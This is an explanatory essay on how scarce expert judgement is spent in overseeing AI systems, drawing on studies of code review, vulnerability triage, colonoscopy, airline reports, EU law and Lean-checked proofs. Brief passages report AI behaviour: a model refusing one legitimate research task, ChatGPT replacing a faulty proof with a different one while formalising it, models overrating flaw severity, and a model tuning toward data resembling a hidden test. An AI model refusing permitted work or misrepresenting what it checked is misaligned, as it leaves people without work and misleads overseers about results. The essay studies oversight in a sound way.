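Using gaze as a substitute for marks assumes that people look at what matters to them, which is only partly true. Kittisut and colleagues cite early research by Harold Kundel's group on radiologists who missed lung nodules. Some made search errors, in which their eyes never settled on the nodule, and others made recognition errors, in which they looked at the nodule but did not recognise it. In the second case, a gaze recording would show that the radiologist viewed the nodule, although it played no part in the diagnosis. Radiologists also look at healthy areas to rule things out, and these fixations look much like fixations on a tumour.

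Agreement between readers is not strong evidence that they share a sense of what matters. *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026) compared the gaze paths of five radiologists on 41 chest X-rays and found average correlations of 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically. The radiologists spent most of their time on the middle of the image, where the heart and lungs are, but a medical student would presumably look there too. In the study by Kittisut and colleagues, the three residents' gaze was at least as useful as the five qualified radiologists', so the networks may have learned mainly where to find the lungs.

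Gaze also changes with the situation. When an AI system's output appeared beside the X-ray, radiologists looked at about half as much of the image on each reading as before (10.3% against 20.6%). They had already seen each X-ray five times by then, so familiarity may explain some of the drop. A model trained on gaze recordings from these later readings would still learn to ignore areas that the same radiologists had once thought worth checking.

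Researchers have tried to link a radiologist's fixations to findings by matching them in time with her dictation. *From Complete Scanpaths to Finding-Level Gaze Targets in Chest Radiography* (2026) points out that this can pick up fixations that belong to other findings, since people may look ahead while they talk. A simple check would be to show the radiologist a map of her fixations after each case and ask her to click on the ones that affected her decision. This would take a few seconds and add her judgment of what mattered to the record of where she looked.

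## Why expert judgement is scarce and how to spend it

Writing criteria, labelling documents and reading X-rays in front of an eye tracker all take experts' time. Expert judgement can be scarce for three reasons, each of which needs a different remedy.

Expert judgement may be scarce because few people are qualified. Perhaps only a handful of programmers know a piece of software well enough to say whether a flaw in it is dangerous, and training another takes years. Qualified people may also have little time, so a hospital with plenty of cardiologists may have none free to label alarms. And there may be few cases to learn from, because people develop expertise from cases whose outcomes they find out. Someone who oversees a system that fails badly once a year gets one such lesson a year, however many hours they work.

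Money can buy more of experts' time if enough qualified people exist, but it can't buy experience of failures that have hardly ever happened. The best recent evidence is about experts' time and comes from software companies, which record who reviewed what.

### When the code doubled

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it goes into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

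The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. AI reviewers took over part of the work.

| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A person's written comments | 39% | 21% |
| A person's approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
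| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of pull requests had tripled, so reviewers were commenting on roughly two-thirds more of them than before, even though the share they commented on had fallen. But the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and handled the extra load by approving roughly twice as many as before without comment. That looks like a limit on how much careful reading one person will do alongside other work.

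The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, so the figures don't show that more faults got through. The AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or the silent approvals may never have caught much. Some faults may also not have surfaced yet, and He and colleagues warn that their measures miss many defects. The study covered a single company, which set no limit on its spending on AI tools.

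*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in code review in a wider survey, covering 224 organisations that work on AI. Since early 2024, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code have fallen by about half. People reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the data by contributor removes this gap, so a few prolific users of AI probably account for much of it.

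Giving reviewers less time has done measurable harm outside AI. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. After promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less often valid.

### A queue of software flaws

Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses Claude models to look for security flaws in open-source software. The software's maintainers, the people who look after its code, have to judge the reports and write the fixes. Anthropic's (2026) counts for 2 November 2026 show where this work accumulates.

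| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without an outside check | 5,087 |
| Answered by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

The clearest sign that expert judgement is scarce comes from Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), which describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". The outside firms had checked only about one in six candidate vulnerabilities.

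The bottom of the table is harder to interpret. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Anthropic's public ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and listed 4,866 more as reported to maintainers. The numbers come from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the figure of 629 is higher than 217 because it includes fixes by maintainers who never answered the report. So maintainers had already fixed roughly 400 of the 4,866.

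Some of the rest have already been read. Maintainers had answered most of the reports, and a flaw can stay open because the fix is difficult or because the maintainer has decided against one. Many reports were also new, since 4,613 of the ledger's 7,349 entries were added after 8 September. Delay can also lead to duplicate reports. The ledger marks 1,654 entries as duplicates, and VulnCheck argues that the longer a finding goes unaddressed, the more likely someone else is to find the same flaw.

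The models were much better at finding real flaws than at judging which ones were serious. Anthropic's May 2026 update, quoted by longform.social, covers 1,752 findings that a model had rated high or critical and outside firms then assessed. The firms confirmed 90.6% as real flaws but only 62.4% as high or critical. Maintainers may be stricter still. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude put 91.5% of flaws in the top two severity ratings, while maintainers put 51.3% there. Part of that gap may come from selection, because Anthropic first sends the findings rated most severe.

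The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, reviewed 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. VulnCheck links these reports to a service that sends findings without an outside check. If that is right, the maintainer's results are consistent with the firms having confirmed 94% of the findings they checked.

This is a shortage of people with the right knowledge as well as of hours. A security firm can reproduce a crash, but the maintainers are the ones who know whether an attacker could reach that part of the code. Paying for more security firms would speed up validation, but it would also leave more findings waiting for the maintainers.

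### Which 200 to read

With a fixed number of hours, the choice of what to review usually matters more than the care of the reviewers. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs a week, of which 100 have serious faults. Experts can review 200 a week, and they notice 90% of the serious faults in what they read. Then:

faults caught = serious faults among the outputs reviewed × share that the reviewers notice

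A random sample of 200 outputs contains about 2 of the 100 faults. Suppose instead that experts first say which outputs deserve attention, perhaps those that recommend a drug dose for a child, and that the 200 outputs chosen this way contain 60 of the faults.

| Choice of outputs | Serious faults among the 200 | Share noticed | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |
| Random, with perfect reviewers | 2 | 100% | 2 |
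| Expert priorities | 60 | 90% | 54 |
| Expert priorities, with careless reviewers | 60 | 50% | 30 |

The experts would have to read 6,000 randomly chosen outputs a week to catch 54 faults. If they instead caught every fault in what they read, they would find about one more every five weeks.

The figure of 60 is a generous assumption, because it means that nearly a third of the selected outputs are seriously faulty when only one in a hundred is faulty overall. Much weaker priorities would still be worth having. If only 10 of the 200 selected outputs were faulty, the experts would catch 9, five times as many as with random choice. Priorities may also make reviewers more alert, since Naito cites evidence that people are especially likely to miss rare errors.

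Good priorities also help with the shortage of cases, because experts who see 60 serious faults a week learn faster than those who see two. But they learn only about the kinds of fault they already thought worth looking for. The other 40 serious faults are among the 9,800 outputs that nobody reads. If the experts used 20 of their 200 weekly reviews on random picks from those outputs, they would find one of the hidden faults about every three months, but they would miss as many as five of the faults they now catch each week. A team might reasonably make that trade only for a system whose failures it doesn't yet understand.

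### Letting an algorithm spend the hours

An organisation with many AI tasks often can't tell in advance which ones the AI does reliably. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, designed an algorithm that estimates this as it spends the budget for human checks. Their main example is a survey in which a language model cheaply predicts how people would answer each question, and a firm pays some real people to answer too. The aim is to estimate the average answer to every question as accurately as possible.

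The firm uses the real answers to correct the predictions. How many it needs depends on what the predictions leave unexplained, which Ye and colleagues measure as the variance of

human answer − λ × AI prediction

Here λ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how far to rely on the AI for that question. They call this variance the question's difficulty. It is low when people all answer alike or when the AI follows their answers closely. If the firm knew every difficulty, the best plan would be to buy answers in proportion to

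√(importance × difficulty ÷ cost of one answer)

Suppose the firm can afford 300 answers to two questions that cost the same and matter equally, with difficulties of 0.04 and 0.16. The square roots are 0.2 and 0.4, so the easier question should get 100 answers and the harder one 200. If the firm decides that the easier question is 16 times as important, the square root of its difficulty times its importance is 0.8, so it should get 200 answers and the harder one 100.

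The algorithm has to estimate how difficult each question is from the answers it buys. It adds a safety margin to each estimate, wider for questions with few answers, so that it doesn't neglect a question that only looked easy at first. It then buys the answer that, by these cautious estimates, would reduce the total error most for its price.

In a real survey with 68 questions, the algorithm needed only up to 4.5% fewer human answers than an even split to reach the same accuracy, even though difficulty varied tenfold. In simulated data, it needed up to 22.7% fewer. The gains were larger in scenarios that Ye and colleagues constructed so that importance and cost varied along with difficulty. In those, the algorithm cut the error by as much as 40%.

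The firm, rather than the algorithm, gives each task a weight for its importance, based for example on the profit at stake or the customers it might lose. In oversight, these weights would have to come from people who can judge which faults are serious. If they got the weights wrong, the algorithm would spend the budget on the wrong tasks, however efficiently it worked.

The goal also differs from catching individual errors. A task on which the AI makes the same mistake every time counts as easy, because a few human answers are enough to correct the AI's average. But that task might need the most checking when someone has to stop each wrong answer before it reaches a patient.

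### Limiting what comes in

Better choices about what to review still leave reviewers with whatever arrives. Naito proposes to limit the arrivals in fields where anyone may submit material and a person must answer for the decision, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. Review keeps up only while

number of submissions × reviewer time for each ≤ reviewer time available

AI can make reviewers' workload grow by a percentage every year, whereas hiring usually adds roughly the same number of reviewers each year. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff once postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. This assumes the growth continues, and nobody knows whether it will, but there are signs of strain. Naito reports that applications to the Japan Patent Office in December 2025 were about 2.7 times the previous month's.

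Under the proposal, an office would estimate the reviewer time each submission needs by counting things such as pages, claims and citations. It would admit only as much as its reviewers can handle, and submitters who exceed their share would have to wait. Nobody would judge the content at this stage, because an AI's judgements would need checking and human judges would use up the hours that the limit is meant to protect.

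Naito's calculations use assumed figures because no office has tried the full scheme. In the median case, the scheme delayed overload by three years compared with strengthening review alone, but most of that advantage disappeared if the scheme's effect on load wore off within about six years. Naito presents it as a way to gain time.

Suppose the organisation in the selection example limits the inflow to 5,000 outputs, half the original number, without looking at their content. Reviewers choosing at random still catch only about 2 faults, but just 50 arrive, so 48 escape. With the full inflow and good priorities, 46 escape. The two measures prevent about the same amount of harm, but the limit also holds back 4,950 sound outputs and delays urgent outputs as long as trivial ones. A limit makes most sense where nobody can easily tell what matters. Organisations can also combine the two measures.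 If the priorities still caught 54% of the faults, only 23 would escape.

Software maintainers have begun to limit the reports they receive. Anthropic said in its May update that some had asked it to slow down its reports. Projects that want more can sign up to receive the models' findings before any person has checked them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends this for projects that already keep up with the verified reports. According to KIberblick, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues since late October. Unlike Naito's limit, that rule requires someone to judge how important a report is, and the person who sends it judges first.

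The company that doubled its pull requests had a simpler option because it had set the target itself. Naito's proposal is for institutions that have no control over their targets.

### Does using AI wear the skill away?

The supply of experts could also shrink if people lose their skills by relying on AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen, and across 20 randomised trials it raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points.

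*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared how the same doctors performed without AI before and after it was introduced. Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the introduction, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

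The study compared two periods rather than two randomly chosen groups, so anything else that changed between them could have caused the drop. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the detection rate, but more of them were men, which raises it, and the drop remained after adjusting for age and sex. Workload is a more serious possibility. The study counts 795 examinations before the change and 1,382 after it (with and without AI), even though it leaves out the first 100 at each centre, so the doctors may have been busier. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, names seasonal variation as another possible cause. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, advises against concluding that AI alone caused the drop.

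The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). They were too rare for a firm conclusion, but the doctors may have become worse mainly at finding growths that matter less.

A later trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

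| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group had changed clearly from the first period to the last. The trial's comparisons were planned in advance and it followed the same doctors for longer, so it is the better test in most respects. But it doesn't quite refute the Polish result. The experienced doctors got no benefit from the AI, so they may never have come to rely on it. The trial's measure also ignored polyps under 5 millimetres, so it would miss a decline in spotting small ones, and the trial's margin of error leaves room for a moderate loss.

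AI may even help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later scored better on quality measures, though the study compared only six people.

On this evidence, skill loss is a risk worth monitoring but not an established effect. Hospitals could monitor it cheaply by switching the AI off on random days and comparing detection rates over time. These studies all measured whether doctors spotted something, and none tested whether doctors became worse at judging how much it mattered.

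In software, the more immediate threat may be to how people learn. He and colleagues note that code review also passes knowledge between coworkers. A junior developer whose changes are approved without comment learns very little from the review.

### Reusing what experts have already said

There is a good argument that the shortage of expert judgement will ease. Experts have to say what matters only once, and others can reuse the answer any number of times. The HealthBench physicians did their work before the first model was tested, and grading the millionth answer takes none of their time.

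Models also need less help than they used to. According to Anthropic, language models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic security test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. If a model can learn experts' priorities from their past decisions, each new version may need fewer experts to correct it.

Naito replies that an AI checker must be checked whenever a person is accountable for the result. That is true, but checking it takes far fewer hours than Naito suggests. Experts can test the checker on a random sample, and a sample of 1,000 outputs gives almost the same precision whether the system produces 100,000 or ten million. The need for experts therefore doesn't have to grow with volume for common faults. Rare faults require much larger samples, or priorities for where to look.

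Naito's point about absolute numbers is harder to answer. If a system's output triples, its serious fault rate must fall by two-thirds just to keep the number of serious faults constant.

The amount of expert time saved by reusing criteria depends mostly on how often what matters changes. A criterion for recognising a heart attack may last for decades, but one written for a particular model's recurring faults may be useless after the next release. A new group of users can also have needs that no earlier criterion covers. Glasswing suggests that models can become very good at detecting flaws while still overrating the importance of those flaws, though better calibration might fix that quickly.

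The studies described here don't show whether the need for experts is falling. A company could find out by recording, for each new model, how many hours its experts spend revising criteria and how often their revisions change a decision. If both numbers kept falling while independent audits found no increase in serious faults, the company could safely give its experts other work.

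## Checking outputs and setting priorities

If a company's experts no longer needed to revise its criteria, the company might keep only reviewers, who check each output against the finished list. Their work is easy to organise, because a manager can count the outputs and divide them up. But there is an argument that output checking is not enough, however well people do it:

1. A check applies a standard that somebody has already fixed.
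2. The choice of tasks, signals and standards decides which faults anyone can see.
3. Checking what a system presents reveals little about what it left out.
4. Therefore output checking cannot replace priority setting.

### Twenty accurate reports

Suppose an airline's crews send in 400 safety reports a month. An AI system reads them all and forwards 20 to the safety office with a summary of each. A reviewer compares every summary with the original report and finds no errors. Three of the other 380 reports are from pilots who felt faint after smelling fumes in the cockpit. The system ranked these reports low because the aircraft were undamaged and landed on time.

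The reviewer made no mistake. The standard was whether each summary matched its report, and even the most careful check against it would not have revealed the fumes. The system would also score well on the usual measures. If all 20 forwarded reports deserved attention and these three were the only omissions, recall was 20 ÷ 23, or 87%, which is higher than many lawyers would require to call a document search complete.

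The best objection is that the office can sample the rejected reports, as lawyers do with the documents they set aside. Suppose the reviewer also reads 38 of the 380, chosen at random. The chance that all three fume reports are among the 342 left unread is

(342 ÷ 380) × (341 ÷ 379) × (340 ÷ 378) = 0.73

so the reviewer has only a 27% chance of seeing even one. Larger samples do better, but they soon use up the time that the system was supposed to save.

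| Rejected reports read | Chance of seeing at least one of the three |
|---|---|
| 38 | 27% |
| 79 | 50% |
| 204 | 90% |

The reviewer must also recognise the report as serious. If reviewers fail to recognise a third of the serious reports they read, the 27% falls to 19%. Finding no serious reports in a sample of 38 is weak evidence that there are none, because at the usual 95% confidence level there could still be as many as 27 among the 380.

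Sampling works better over time. If three such reports arrive every month, ten monthly samples of 38 give a 96% chance of finding at least one. By then, though, 30 crews will have reported fumes. Sampling is therefore a good way to find recurring faults that do limited harm in the meantime, but it is likely to miss a rare event that could bring down an aircraft.

An experienced safety officer could have dealt with the fumes in one sentence, by telling the system to forward any report of a strange smell or an unwell pilot. Setting that priority might bring the office a few extra reports a month. But it helps only with dangers the officer thinks of, so the airline would still need to sample the rejected reports to find others. Someone also has to decide that those reports are worth sampling, which is another decision about what to watch.

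### What reviewers learn by reviewing

Checks also don't always seem to apply a fixed standard, because people's criteria change as they read outputs and discover what they want from them. Gaube and colleagues count retraining or redesigning a system among the ways an overseer can intervene. For example, a reviewer who notices that most of the forwarded reports concern dented cargo doors may suggest changing the system to rank such reports lower.

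A reviewer who does this has begun to set priorities. The example therefore shows that checking and setting priorities often belong to the same job, and that a company would be unwise to separate them completely. It doesn't show that checking alone is enough. Whether reviewers can use what they learn depends on whether they have time to think about the standard and a way to get it changed.

What reviewers learn also depends on which cases the system shows them. After a year of reading forwarded reports, the airline's reviewer would know a great deal about cargo doors but still nothing about fumes. So reviewers can do much to improve a standard for the kinds of cases they see, but they need another source of cases to learn about the kinds they don't.

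### How developers oversee their agents

Experienced users of AI do a lot of oversight before there is any output to check. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 about their work with coding agents, which are programs that plan and carry out programming tasks. The developers described four kinds of oversight:

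- They configured the agent before giving it a task, for example by listing things it must never delete.
- They planned the task with the agent, often splitting it into small parts or writing the crucial lines of code themselves.
- They occasionally watched the agent at work.
- They reviewed the finished code.

One developer called the agent's file of standing instructions "the most important asset". Another had stopped leaving agents alone with a project, because an agent would make an important technical decision in one part and, hours later, a different one in another part. Each part might pass review on its own even though the parts didn't fit together.

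A third developer explained how an agent can follow an instruction and still miss its point. Someone asks for a program that travels from X to Y with a break at T, and the agent writes exactly that. An experienced programmer would see that the length of the break should be adjustable. A reviewer who checks the code only against the instruction would approve it.

These interviews are good evidence that people who know the work don't rely on output checking alone, but they don't show that the earlier work prevents faults, because nobody counted faults. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and most had generous budgets for AI. The interviewers asked what developers did before, during and after an agent's run, so the questions partly shaped the four categories. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made it easy to skip watching them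 work. Agents now work for much longer without help, which probably makes the initial plan matter more.

One of the developers argued that a person or an AI can write the test cases, but people must review them and take full responsibility for them. If people also make sure that the specification captures exactly what the product manager or designer wants, the developer said, nobody needs to read the code. This form of output checking could work, but only because the tests would contain every decision about what matters. Deciding what the tests must cover is priority setting, and for most software it would be very hard to finish.

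### When people stop looking closely

Reviewers are often less careful than the argument so far has assumed. The developers talked about reviewing more than any other kind of oversight, and Dhanorkar and colleagues found four shortcuts they took. They assumed that the agent had followed the agreed plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. This developer had read every line and thought the code "looked legit".

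Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is the most worrying of these habits, because that is where people are least able to spot a mistake. One developer gave two different agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed. Comparing two agents is better than asking one, but agents that learned from similar text can make the same mistake.

Time spent setting priorities can weaken the later check of the output. Developers put a lot of work into plans partly to have less to review later, and some then judged the code by how good the plan looked, even though an agent may depart from its plan. One developer instead approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on the developer knowing exactly how the code worked.

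Other recent evidence supports this but does not show how much harm results. Reviewers at the company that doubled its code changes approved more of them without comment. Radiologists looked at less of each X-ray when it was shown with an AI system's output, though familiarity with the images may explain some of that. Gaube and colleagues cite studies, one from 2025, in which overseers failed to notice wrong outputs or introduced their own errors and biases.

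None of this shows that setting priorities is inherently better than checking outputs. A safety officer who uses the system's summary of the month's 400 reports to decide what deserves attention may rely on the system as heavily as the reviewer does. To decide well, the officer needs some information that the system did not select.

### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act deals with over-reliance directly. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the Act's text on human oversight as amended in July 2026, requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, decide not to use the output or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain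 aware of the tendency to rely on such systems too much. Awareness may not help much, since one developer admitted to trusting the model about unfamiliar code libraries and kept doing so.

Most of these abilities concern a system that is already running. The list has no clear counterpart to the developers' habits of restricting an agent beforehand and planning its work with it. The Act assigns much of this earlier work to the company that builds the system, which must identify and manage the system's risks under a different article. Legislators also set the broadest priority themselves in Article 14, which defines the purpose of oversight as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

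If the airline's system came under these rules, the reviewer could reject any of the 20 summaries. The power to override an output would not help with a report the system left out, because there would be no output to override. The duty to make monitoring possible could help more, but only if the company that built the system took it as a reason to let the reviewer see the reports the system had rejected.

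One paragraph of the article deals purely with checking outputs. When a system identifies someone from biometric data such as a face, nobody may act on the result until two people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. Checking suits this task because both people understand the question and can compare the same two images. It protects people from false matches, but it doesn't help when the system fails to recognise someone, because there is then no match to confirm.

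None of these duties applies yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws regulate.

### A proof that a computer checked

Output checking works best when a single standard covers everything that could be wrong with the output. Mathematics comes closest to this, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be the strongest challenge to the view that checking is never enough.

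The Riemann Hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a function connected with the prime numbers equals zero. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The following day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, though no person had read it through. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

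This is a serious objection to the premise that earlier choices decide which faults people can see. In such a proof, the rule that each line must follow from the ones before it catches every error of reasoning, including kinds nobody has thought of, but hospitals and airlines have no rule like that.

Human judgement still entered in several places, most importantly in the statement of the theorem. Eight days before the release, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask about any proof in Lean: whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement and not another, and whether the proof is valid or exploits a bug in Lean. A computer can answer the last three, but the first requires human judgement about whether the code matches an idea.

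Buzzard's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, the result that no three positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number of 3 or more. A careless author might write this in Lean for the "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. The statement would then be false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake would do little damage, since a false statement has no valid proof. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author required n to be both greater than 3 and less than 3, the statement would be true only because it covered no cases, and Lean would accept a proof of a line or two.

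Specialists in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's main library. Two independent programs then confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also explained why the formal theorems mean what they should and searched all 175,187 files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption.

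Other statements are much harder to vet. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. He thought by far the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. This counts somewhat against the idea that a check can only apply its standard, because the successful check also made the standard more credible.

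People also decided what would count as a sufficient check. The proof might have contained malicious code, so they tested an inert copy. Lean might have had a bug, as it did earlier in the year, so they ran several checkers that different people had written in different programming languages. Two of the checkers came with proofs that they can't accept a false proof, given the usual foundations of mathematics.

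A check that covers all errors of reasoning can still miss what a particular reader cares about. Of the 290 theorems that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed could easily assume it did. One paper announced a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proved one of the paper's corollaries.

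The written argument may also differ from the one the computer checked. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it produced a correct proof instead. Lean accepted that proof, but this did not show that the original was valid.

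Bastounis and colleagues found similar gaps in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. In one place, OpenAI's paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the Lean code uses five and so proves something weaker. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not say that the paper is wrong. The gap doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but anyone who wants to use the sharper bound in other work can't rely on the computer's check.

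Alpöge's proof had no written version that could contain errors, but without one, mathematicians have little to learn from yet. Rubinstein has begun writing a guide with the help of three AI systems. The 265-page draft of 22 November reduced the hypothesis to 13 assumptions that it did not prove, some of them taken from the Lean code. Deciding which ideas in the 17 million lines deserve an explanation requires a judgement of relevance, which Lean cannot make.

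Someone also had to choose the problem. Torres cites Quanta Magazine's account of Alpöge's work with Claude, which took months of repeated, expert-guided attempts. By contrast, most of the results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. Mathematicians have similar worries about what to do next. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome putting all of mathematics into a form that computers can check, but they fear that doing it as fast as possible would probably cause lasting damage, however good AI has become at proving theorems.

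People relied almost entirely on output checking to establish whether the hypothesis is true. Their own contribution was a short definition that they had written and vetted before the proof existed. This limits the argument against output checking. Where people can state exactly what they want, setting priorities may take little time and need doing only once. The airline can't state exactly what it wants, because nobody can write a complete definition of a report that matters.

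### Can models set the priorities?

A model might also have made some of these human contributions. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a staff member had earlier asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it improved a related result without being asked. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros lie where the hypothesis puts them, and Claude raised this to 67.2%. In Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland says the work showed that AI can do interesting research, "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it."

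The best measurements come from research on AI itself. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments. It used eight research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model, each with a score to maximise. The model under test proposed an experiment, a separate coding agent carried it out and reported the result, and the model decided what to try next. Every run used the same coding agent, so differences in the models' programming skill mattered much less. Each run could use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip.

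For comparison, 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and only the best attempt on each task counted. Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much computing the experts and the models needed to reach the same score. If the best expert took 40 hours and a model took 20, the model was twice as efficient. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone barely changed the result. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

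The wide range leaves the size of the advantage uncertain, but the result is hard to dismiss. Choosing the next experiment means judging which of many possibilities deserves attention for a given purpose. Dennett's robots lacked this skill, and here a model exercised it better than the best of several specialists. The efficiency of leading models had also been doubling about every three months since December 2025. These results count against the view that judging relevance will remain a human speciality.

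According to the blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, Anthropic compared the next steps that models proposed in real research sessions with the researchers' own. Opus 4.7's steps came out better in 50% of cases, and Claude Mythos's in 60%.

### Choosing experiments and choosing goals

In TasteVal, people had already chosen the problem and the score. Jaffe and Sherburn say they did not measure the ability to pick problems worth solving. It is unclear whether that ability differs from the one they did measure.

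Checking outputs and setting priorities are often the same task. Most goals serve some further goal, and people can test how well they serve it, so choosing such a goal is much like choosing an experiment. An airline wants fewer fumes in its cockpits because fumes can disable pilots, and it wants alert pilots to avoid crashes. Given the aim of preventing crashes and good data on what precedes them, a model could identify fumes as a higher priority than cargo doors, and might well do so before the safety officer did.

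In practice, a good score is often missing. To test how models perform without one, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of their tasks. The models received a rough description of the aim and had to find their own way to measure progress. The table shows their efficiency with and without the score, relative to the best experts, who always had it.

| Model | With the score | Without the score |
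|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

Efficiency fell by half or more, though with only four tasks the drop could be due to chance. The experts might also have done worse without a score, so the right-hand column may understate how well the models compare with them. Without a score, both models sensibly built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled what it guessed was in the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on a part of its training data that it had set aside, and the results often predicted the real score poorly.

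Models were also worse than experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. This is a weakness in deciding which signals matter, but better training or a standing instruction might soon correct it.

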